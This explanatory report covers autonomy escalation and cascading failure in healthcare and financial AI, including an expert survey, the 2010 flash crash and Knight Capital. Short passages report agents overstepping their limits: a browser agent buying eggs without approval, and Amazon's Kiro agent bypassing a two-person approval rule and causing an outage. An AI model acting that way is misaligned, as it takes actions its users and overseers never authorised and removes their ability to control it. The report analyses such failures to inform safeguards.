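# Autonomy escalation, regulatory exposure and cascading failure in healthcare and financial AI

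## What autonomy escalation and cascading failure mean

Autonomy escalation is an increase in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does without a person's approval. Cascading failure is a failure in one part of a connected system that causes failures in other parts. Both are concerns in healthcare and finance because hospitals, insurers, banks and trading firms are letting software do tasks that employees used to approve one at a time, and each relies on the records, payments and programs of many other organisations. Organisations in both sectors also have heavy regulatory exposure, meaning the legal duties, penalties, lawsuits and supervisory action they face when their AI systems fail. Writers on AI risk therefore often name the two sectors as places where a mistake would do serious damage, bring penalties and spread quickly.

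Some of the evidence for that claim comes from cascades that did not involve modern AI, including several of the best-documented ones in these sectors. These cases can show how tightly firms depend on one another and how fast problems spread between them, but not how often an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, with little human direction) will make the mistake that starts such a cascade.

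### Three routes to greater autonomy

In autonomy escalation, people stop taking part in steps that used to need them. The term has no settled definition, and software engineers use "escalation" for nearly the opposite. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on software design for regulated settings, uses the word for a pause that an agent starts in order to hand a step to a person.

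*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and treats this as a separate choice from how capable the agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance scheme from a large enterprise, applies the same distinction: an assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy it may have but does not decide it. Autonomy can therefore grow even when the underlying model does not change. Defining autonomy as a design choice covers only what someone chose to hand over, but autonomy also grows without anyone choosing it. A fuller definition needs to include three ways it can grow: someone formally grants it, review becomes nominal, or a system exceeds its permission.

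In the simplest case, someone formally grants a system more autonomy. For example, a clinic where a receptionist confirms every rebooked appointment might change a setting so that the scheduling software rebooks by itself. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a cautious way to grant autonomy, one skill at a time. An agent would move up a level only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and would drop back automatically if quality fell. Commercial grants can be much simpler. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several subscription plans would stop asking the user to approve each action and would instead use an automated check to block risky ones.

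Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that approvals had largely stopped working, which is the second route. Nominal review is human approval that exists on paper but is too quick or too deferential to catch errors. It develops when people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes it worse. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. A controlled test gives better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 13.6% of them refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap deserves some caution, because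 Anthropic sells the product that did better and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, but these caveats don't explain the decline within a session as easily.

Independent data show a smaller effect in the same direction. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. The study did not measure the code's quality, so some of the extra trust may have been earned if the agents improved. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) said they had given up on reviewing because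 of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Human review can remain careful in some settings. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look harder when they can see what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. All of this evidence comes from software work, so applying it to a claims clerk or a loan officer is an inference, though a reasonable one.

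In the remaining route, a system exceeds its permission. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 publicly documented incidents. In 261 of them, the system reached further or did more than the user had understood they were delegating. Most of those, 170, arose where the user was involved at every step, so overstepping does not require a highly autonomous agent. The counts reflect what people reported and don't measure how common such failures are in use. In one of the worse cases, an agent picked up authority that nobody meant it to have. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to repair a bug, was running with an engineer's high-level access rights. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve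 any change to live systems and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

### A ladder of autonomy

Saying that autonomy has grown requires a scale, and many exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several current scales, which differ in what they count. Regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, have their own. Four levels are enough for most purposes. The finance examples below come from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The draft's lead author once headed the US regulator of national banks. The healthcare examples are illustrations.

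| Rung | The person's part | In finance | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Does the task | A tool summarises an earnings call for an analyst | A program lists a patient's recent test results |
| Recommending | Decides and acts | A tool drafts a client email, which the manager edits and sends | A program suggests a dose, which the doctor prescribes or changes |
| Acting under supervision | Approves actions, or steps in on request | A loan agent fills in an application but pauses before each write to the bank's systems | An agent prepares a prescription renewal and waits for a signature |
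| Acting alone | Learns of it afterwards | A card-fraud model declines a payment within milliseconds, inside preset rules | An agent renews the prescription |

Supervision covers a wide range of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues split it into a lower level, where an agent needs approval for every material action, and a higher one, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. They place a system by its approval logs rather than its settings. If reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others, the system belongs on the lower level. If they consistently accept proposals by reflex, it belongs on the higher level whatever its configuration. By this standard, a system in a hospital or bank can move up a level without any change to its software. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by inserting harmless but wrong proposals and seeing how many they catch.

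A higher rung is not always a more dangerous one. An agent that reads records unsupervised may be a smaller risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, because the wire cannot be called back. And an agent acting alone with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a supervised one whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the point into a formula:

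Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × expected severity of the harm

Autonomy affects the middle term. A more autonomous system can do more damage without failing more often, because fewer people are in a position to catch a failure before it causes harm.

### Three ways failure spreads

In contagion, one unit's failure directly causes the next. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) gives an example in which an agent misclassifies one transaction, linked systems and other agents adopt the error, and the bank ends up with misstated accounts or a compliance violation. The remedy is to control the links between units. Hsu and colleagues list checks on the messages that agents exchange, separate credentials for each agent, and limits on how far a failure can spread. Buying the next system in the chain from a different supplier helps very little if that system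 accepts the same wrong entry.

In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they depend on the same supplier, model or data. The failure does not spread from one unit to another, so cutting the links between them does not help. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on a single in-house platform. Hsu and colleagues warn that on such a platform, one compromised entry in the shared catalogue of tools would appear in every agent at once, and inspecting the agents one by one would miss it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents built on similar language models can likewise share weak spots. A real alternative helps, whether it is a second supplier, a differently built model or a manual procedure that staff have practised recently.

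Correlated response, or herding, happens when separate systems react to the same signal in the same way at the same time, even if none of them is faulty. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models from three companies a fake headline about a stock, and all three sold the whole position. When 400 agents in a simulated market decided as these models did, the price crashed in every run. Using models from different suppliers would not have protected the market here, because the models behaved alike. The natural remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule or device that automatically halts activity when a limit is crossed, but it has to suit the failure. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never triggered in the headline runs, while automatic halts and hard loss limits placed outside the models prevented the crash. The simulated agents each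 sold everything in one order, which is a harsh assumption, so the result is better evidence of which controls work than of how likely a crash is.

Real events often combine common-cause failure and contagion. A supplier's outage can hit a thousand clinics at once, and the clinics' unpaid bills can then spread the trouble to others. Each part needs its own remedy, so "cascading failure" on its own is too vague a diagnosis to act on.

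### Three calculations

If an agent handles a task in 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five fails. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that every step is equally reliable, that the task needs all of them, and that no errors are corrected along the way. The success rate is usually higher when these assumptions don't hold. If a check between steps catches and corrects half of the errors, it rises to about 90%. If errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks, more than 82% of the remaining tasks succeed.

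The arithmetic of contagion resembles that of an epidemic. Let each failure cause R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R others, those lead to R² more, and the expected total, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. With R at 1 or above the sum is infinite, and the spread may not die out until it runs out of systems to reach or somebody stops it. The formula assumes that R stays the same from one round to the next and that there are always fresh systems to infect. Neither assumption holds for long in a real network, and rates of spread measured in experiments with groups of agents are a better guide than assumed ones. The formula also gives only an average. Most cascades will be much smaller, while a few are far larger.

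Nominal review can make cascading failures larger. In an invented example, each failure sends a faulty record to three other systems, a person checks each transfer, and every error that gets past the check causes a new failure. If the checkers catch 80% of errors, each failure causes 0.6 new ones on average (R = 0.6), and the expected total is 2.5 failures. If habit lowers their catch rate to 60%, R rises to 1.2 and the cascade may not end by itself, even though the software and the network have not changed.

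Systems that share a dependency are more likely to fail together than independent ones. If three independent systems each fail 5% of the time, all three fail together with probability 0.05³, which is 0.0125%, or once in 8,000 occasions. If all three run on one model that fails as a whole, the figure is 5%, which is 400 times higher. Most arrangements fall somewhere between these extremes, but if only a tenth of each system's failures come from a common source, the chance of losing all three is already about 0.5%, some forty times the independent figure. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, so the number of systems can greatly overstate how much independence there is.

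The average number of failures is 0.15 per occasion whether or not the systems share a model. Sharing lowers the chance of any failure on a given occasion from about 14% to 5%, but the failures then happen together, leaving no working system to take over. Since a single hospital or bank has the same failure rate either way, it has little reason of its own to pay for a different model, though a supervisor responsible for the whole sector has reason to want variety.

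The same four questions then apply to any failure in a hospital, an insurer or a bank. Did the system's autonomy grow by formal grant, through review that became nominal, or because the system exceeded its permission? Did the failure spread, and if so, how? What stopped it? Who paid for it, or had to answer for it in court or to a regulator? Nominal review complicates the last question because the employee who clicked "approve" is formally responsible for a decision that the machine made in practice.

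## The expert survey that ranked the sectors

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks and rate how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to them. The experts rated finance, information and national security as the three most vulnerable sectors. Health care was not in the top three, but it received high ratings for several risks, so the survey partly supports the common practice of singling out finance and health care together.

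### How the panel reached its ratings

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the panellists gave ratings and optional reasons. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity limits the influence of well-known experts, and reading other people's reasons helps panellists notice when they have misunderstood a definition. But the method can also produce agreement without new evidence. One panellist raised education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents after reading others' comments.

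Panellists rated vulnerability from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Vulnerability combined exposure (how much people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems) and sensitivity (how much direct or indirect harm would follow if the risk occurred). Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and most to match it exactly (over 60% in the paper's methods section, over 50% in a supplement). Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

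### Where finance and health care came out

Saeri and colleagues ordered the sectors by their average vulnerability across all the risks. Information scored 4 to 5 for harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy, and national security scored the same for dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. Finance had similarly high ratings for fraud and scams, attacks on AI systems, and "AI system safety failures", a phrase that matches a family of six risks in the survey. Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts mostly scored 2 or 3.

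Five of the 24 risks bear most closely on autonomy escalation and cascading failure.

| Risk in the survey | What it covers | Panellists with expertise in it | Nearest concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | People trust or depend on AI too much | 111 | Automation bias and nominal review |
| Loss of human agency | People hand key decisions to AI | 127 | Formal grants of autonomy |
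| AI pursuing its own goals | AI acts against the aims of its designers or users | 125 | Systems that exceed their permission |
| Lack of capability or robustness | AI performs unreliably when conditions change | 127 | The failure that starts a cascade |
| Multi-agent risks | Interacting agents conflict, collude or set off cascading failures | 109 | Contagion and correlated response |

Health care's rating of 4 for overreliance is the one closest to nominal review, but it is an imperfect measure because the survey's definition of overreliance also includes emotional dependence on chatbots. A panellist might have been thinking of lonely patients rather than doctors who approve whatever a program suggests. One panellist did describe nominal review, arguing that generative AI is right so often that people stop being suspicious of it and then miss its large errors. Anthropic's test of permission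 prompts found the same decline in attention within a single session.

The panel ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks for expected severity, but it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people, or that experts were reacting to risks that are prominent outside their own field. A harm can also be common but rarely catastrophic. A hospital that overlooks one wrong dose a week has a serious problem, but that problem would score low on a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

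In their written comments, panellists described how failures could cascade but gave no measurements. One warned that connecting unpredictable AI systems and giving them more permissions would spread failures through all of them. Another imagined AI agents acting alike and setting off a financial meltdown, but thought developers could prevent this fairly easily with a little coordination, for example through a jointly owned insurer that set minimum safety standards.

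### Do the reasons single out these sectors?

One panellist wrote that in information, national security and finance, AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making" and failures have immediate, large-scale consequences. This largely restates the survey's definition of vulnerability, since embedding is a form of exposure and sensitivity is a measure of how bad the consequences are. It explains the ranking only if banks and hospitals differ from other organisations in these respects.

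Embedding alone doesn't set the sectors far apart. The panellist who raised education's rating pointed out that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools, that schools hold private records, that their technical oversight is uneven, and that agents could repeat one another's errors across course materials. Most of this would also be true of a hospital. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI enters important decisions. Slattery, one of the researchers, emphasises the differences. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, he told Burnham that each of the top three sectors is vulnerable because of its specific characteristics, and in finance he pointed to failures that could affect the wider economy.

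The consequences of failure do separate the sectors, but they also differ between finance and health care. A wrong drug dose can do permanent harm, but it usually reaches one patient at a time unless many hospitals run the same faulty system. A bank can often refund a mistaken payment, but a pricing or trading error can affect thousands of accounts before anyone notices. Immediate consequences can't fully explain the ranking, because a power cut also does immediate, widespread harm, and the survey's category for trade, transport and utilities did not make the top three. The most likely reason is that the panel thought those industries depended less on AI.

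Another argument is that finance attracts attackers. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, a report on AI in Canadian finance from the country's financial supervisor, describes fraudsters and cybercriminals working faster and on a larger scale than before. But money attracts criminals in other sectors too. One panellist rated real estate much higher than colleagues did because large sums pass between many small, poorly coordinated parties and fraudsters have already sold houses they didn't own. Banks have better defences. Axios' *Financial sector most susceptible to AI-powered cyberattacks* (2025) quotes an executive at the security firm Deep Instinct who had spent nearly 25 years in security at Citi. He said finance was more resilient because it had taken cyber threats seriously since the early 1990s. He has an interest in praising security spending, but he points to a gap in the survey, whose definition of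 vulnerability doesn't include defences as a separate factor.

Health care faces attacks as well, often through its suppliers. Healthcare Dive reported in 2024 that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, had ranked cyber threats at suppliers third on its list of health technology hazards. In both sectors, though, an attack doesn't require the victim to have given its own AI more autonomy. A criminal can use a cloned voice to defraud a bank that runs no AI. The high rating for fraud is therefore poor evidence about autonomy escalation, although attacks on a bank's own AI agents are more relevant.

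EFR (2026), a European finance industry group, adds trust to the list, describing finance and insurance as "trust-dependent sectors". Hospitals also depend on trust, but a patient with chest pain will probably still go to the nearest one after reading about an AI error there. Bank depositors can move their money out within minutes, and each withdrawal weakens the bank for everyone who stays. Doubt can therefore spread a failure in banking even when no faulty data passes between systems.

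The remaining reason, "regulatory exposure from AI system failures", comes from a single panellist writing about finance. Regulation makes a failure more expensive for the firm responsible, but the strictness of the rules doesn't match the ranking well. Health care is also strictly regulated (one panellist noted demands for explainable clinical decisions), yet it ranks below information, which includes film studios and publishers. The argument also mixes harm to firms with harm to the public. If a regulator doubles its fines and banks become more careful, the banks' regulatory exposure has increased even though their customers are safer.

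The panel assigned the main responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, giving both a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI decisions mostly received 2 or 3. Hospitals and banks that use AI fell in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Some panellists wanted more from them, and one argued that firms buying AI models can ignore even effective safeguards against overreliance and often have reasons to. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it. In a hospital, for example, the developer could blame the settings, the hospital could blame the doctor, and the doctor could say that the system had been reliable until then.

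### What the ratings can support

The panellists judged how badly each sector would fare if a risk came about. They did not judge how much a sector's AI systems do without approval or whether that amount is growing, so the survey did not measure autonomy escalation. Showing escalation would require comparing the same organisations over time, for instance by checking how often staff reject an AI system's proposals now and a year later. The ratings are also a snapshot from a fast-moving period. The last round closed in November 2025, about nine months before Anthropic's coding agent stopped asking for approval of each action by default.

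The ratings are beliefs that nobody has tested against what later happened. The experts qualified through their work on AI risk, not through experience in banking or medicine, and about 45% of those who gave an employer type worked at universities. Some had nominated themselves, and such volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and cite research in which subject experts gave much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

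News coverage has sometimes made the results sound firmer than they are. CFO Dive reported that rogue or weaponised AI had a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and, in the same sentence, called finance an especially vulnerable sector. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world, assuming no new safeguards. It rated the sectors separately, on the five-point scale, and did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe in finance.

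The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 co-authors list the bank as their affiliation. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on how the researchers collected, analysed or reported the data. A ranking that shows finance as vulnerable doesn't obviously benefit a bank. But a sponsor can still affect which questions researchers ask, and a hospital group might have wanted more questions about patients.

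The boundaries between sectors also affect how far the results apply. The survey classes insurance companies as finance, so a health insurer's wrongful refusal to pay for treatment would probably count as a financial failure, even though it harms a patient. It classes data-processing firms as information, so a common-cause failure at one that supplies hospitals could count under neither health care nor finance. Averaging across 24 risks also makes the results harder to interpret. For example, one panellist called finance extremely vulnerable to AI's environmental harm because climate change undermines insurers' models of natural disasters. This concern may well be valid, but it is unrelated to the risk of a bank letting software approve loans.

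Regulated sectors may also look riskier because they have to disclose more. Suppose banks and hotels each have 100 AI failures a year, but 80 of the banks' failures become public and only 20 of the hotels' do. Anyone relying on public reports would conclude that banks fail four times as often. Experts who follow the news and incident databases could absorb the same bias without noticing it. One panellist's comment suggests how a low-profile group can be overlooked. The survey's category for accommodation, food and other services ranked among the least vulnerable, but it also includes charities and other civic groups, and the panellist recalled a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

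Disclosure can't explain the whole ranking, because the information sector came out at or near the top even though its publishers and film studios have no reporting duties comparable to those of banks. The panel may have been right that finance relies more on AI than hotels do. To separate real risk from visibility, researchers would need to count failures the same way in every sector, for example by auditing random samples of AI decisions in banks, hospitals, schools and hotels.

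## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Finance has well-documented cases of automated systems doing serious damage within minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of faulty trading cost Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, more than $460 million, while the rest of the market kept working. The programs involved traded without a person approving each order, although they followed fixed rules and had none of the abilities of modern AI.

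### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. It drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, in which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

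Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day, and fewer orders than usual were waiting to be filled. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

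This rule works well when high volume means that many people want to buy. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's warning that volume is not a reliable guide to liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price) when markets are volatile. E-mini volume more than tripled, from about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes after 2:30 to 248,000 in the five minutes after 2:40, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a paper by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Some of this came from high-frequency traders (automated firms that trade very rapidly and try to hold only small positions) trading the same contracts among themselves. If two such firms pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and the algorithm sells another 900, even though there are no new lasting buyers.

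At first, other traders absorbed the selling, including arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. As the futures became cheap, arbitrageurs bought them and sold either the matching shares or a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the fall to the stock market, and between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures and the fund each dropped about 3%. The contagion passed through prices rather than faulty data, and each arbitrage trade made sense by itself.

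By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard halts trading when stop orders would cause trades outside a set range, six index points either way for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and the market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although buyers might have returned at those prices anyway.

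The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 an Accenture share traded for one cent, probably at a placeholder price that a dealer had posted without expecting a trade. Small investors' stop orders added to the selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

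Nasdaq announced it would cancel trades made more than 60% away from the market price. This rescued investors who had sold for pennies, but not those who had sold at half price. CME Group cancelled none of its futures trades.

### The dispute over causes

In a June 2010 survey cited in slides for *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of US financial advisers to retail investors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the crash. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often they traded and how small their positions stayed. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' positions and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

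The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also resold what they had bought, including about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price dropped further. Their trading could therefore have done harm even if their behaviour had not changed. A firm that quickly resells what it buys is useful when longer-term buyers are available, but on 6 May such firms were competing with the mutual fund for the few who were left.

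The records also cover only completed trades, so they can't settle claims about orders that traders placed and then cancelled. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. They said his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year, but how much his orders contributed is still disputed.

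CME Group offered a competing explanation four days after the crash. It found no sign that algorithms in its futures market had caused the fall, and suspected that the stock exchanges' differing rules for slowing trading were to blame. CME Group had an obvious interest in showing that its own market was not at fault. Its explanation fits Accenture, but not the start of the crash, since its own data show the futures falling first. It also doesn't fit 3M, another of its examples, which hit its low at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in it.

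Nanex, a market data company, doubted that the mutual fund's order was so forceful, arguing that the algorithm always waited for buyers to accept its price. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the arbitrage link between the futures and the index fund may have broken down during the crash.

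In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, because the main accounts explain different parts of the event. The large order best explains why the fall began when it did. The fast traders' small capacity helps explain why the fall got so steep, and the lack of coordination between exchanges helps explain why some shares fell to a cent after the futures had started to recover.

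### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, has a much clearer cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces it to old code called Power Peg. The code was part of a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

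In July 2012 Knight prepared for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

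From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. Orders carrying the reused setting then reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies.

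Senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. The position appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

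Nobody had decided to let the router trade on this scale with Knight's own money. An installation mistake allowed it to exceed its permission, and supervision was little better than nominal review because people watching a slow screen could not keep up.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The trading loss was about 38 times the penalty, so a firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent such a failure, even without the threat of a fine. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders.

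The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement saying only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

### Why Knight's loss did not spread

Knight's errors affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors overpaid for shares and others sold at unusually good prices. But several features of the failure kept it from growing.

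The most important difference was probably that Knight's router bought as well as sold. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. These trades pushed some prices up and others down, so they did little to move the market as a whole in either direction. In 2010, a large seller had pushed down the price of a contract that traders use to price the entire market.

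The faulty code was also Knight's own, so other brokers did not run it, and the firms that traded with Knight received genuine shares or money rather than corrupted records. R, as used in the earlier arithmetic, was low because Knight's failure gave other firms no fault to pass on. If several brokers had used routing software from a common supplier, the same fault could have affected all of them that morning.

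Knight's loss could still have spread to other firms through unpaid debts. Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements and survived because outside investors put in $400 million within days. If it had collapsed before settling its trades, other firms might have lost money too. Whether the loss spread therefore depended partly on its size and on investors' willingness to rescue a firm whose business was otherwise sound.

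### A false tweet in 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered soon after the agency and the White House denied the story. Many sellers had reacted to the same false report. Some of them were probably programs that scan the news for alarming words, although people read the tweet too.

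False news could move prices quickly even before social media. Wang and Saxena describe a fake press release in 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Firms can protect themselves by waiting for a second source, but if the news is true, a firm that waits will sell after its rivals and get a worse price. Each firm therefore has a reason to react first, even though the market would be safer if they all checked.

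### Which controls stop which failures

After 2010, regulators and exchanges introduced or tightened controls that work at different points, each better suited to some ways a failure can spread than to others.

| Control | What it does | Spread it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading when an index falls by a set percentage | Correlated selling across the market |
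| Price band | Blocks trades in a share too far from its recent price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the limit | Correlated selling in one share, and contagion between exchanges |
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects a broker's orders if they look mistaken or exceed its financial limits | Contagion from a faulty system, before its orders reach the market |
| Kill switch | Disconnects a system that is misbehaving | Contagion from a faulty system that has already begun trading |

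The United States already had market-wide trading halts in 2010, but the first required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash. In 2013 the exchanges began basing the halts on the broader S&P 500 and lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall as large as the one in 2010 would probably trigger the first halt now. The halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

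Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. Price bands later replaced those pauses. The bands apply on every US stock exchange, which addresses the problem seen in Accenture shares, when orders moved from an exchange that had slowed trading to others that had not. Neither bands nor market-wide halts would have reliably prevented Knight's losses, because a firm can lose huge sums by making thousands of unwanted trades at fairly normal prices.

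Pre-trade limits suit that problem better. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block duplicate orders and any that would take them past a preset financial threshold. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure, so the firm's problem was poor compliance rather than a missing rule. A limit on the size of each order can still miss a large total. In 2010, CME Group capped single E-mini orders at 2,000 contracts, which would catch a typing error but not an algorithm that sold 75,000 contracts in small pieces.

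*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the ability to halt a system when it behaves abnormally as one of the expected controls. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies but not for its router. A kill switch would have limited the damage, though it could not have undone trades already made. When falling prices lead several trading firms to disconnect at once, each may be taking a sensible precaution, but together they leave the remaining sellers with even fewer buyers.

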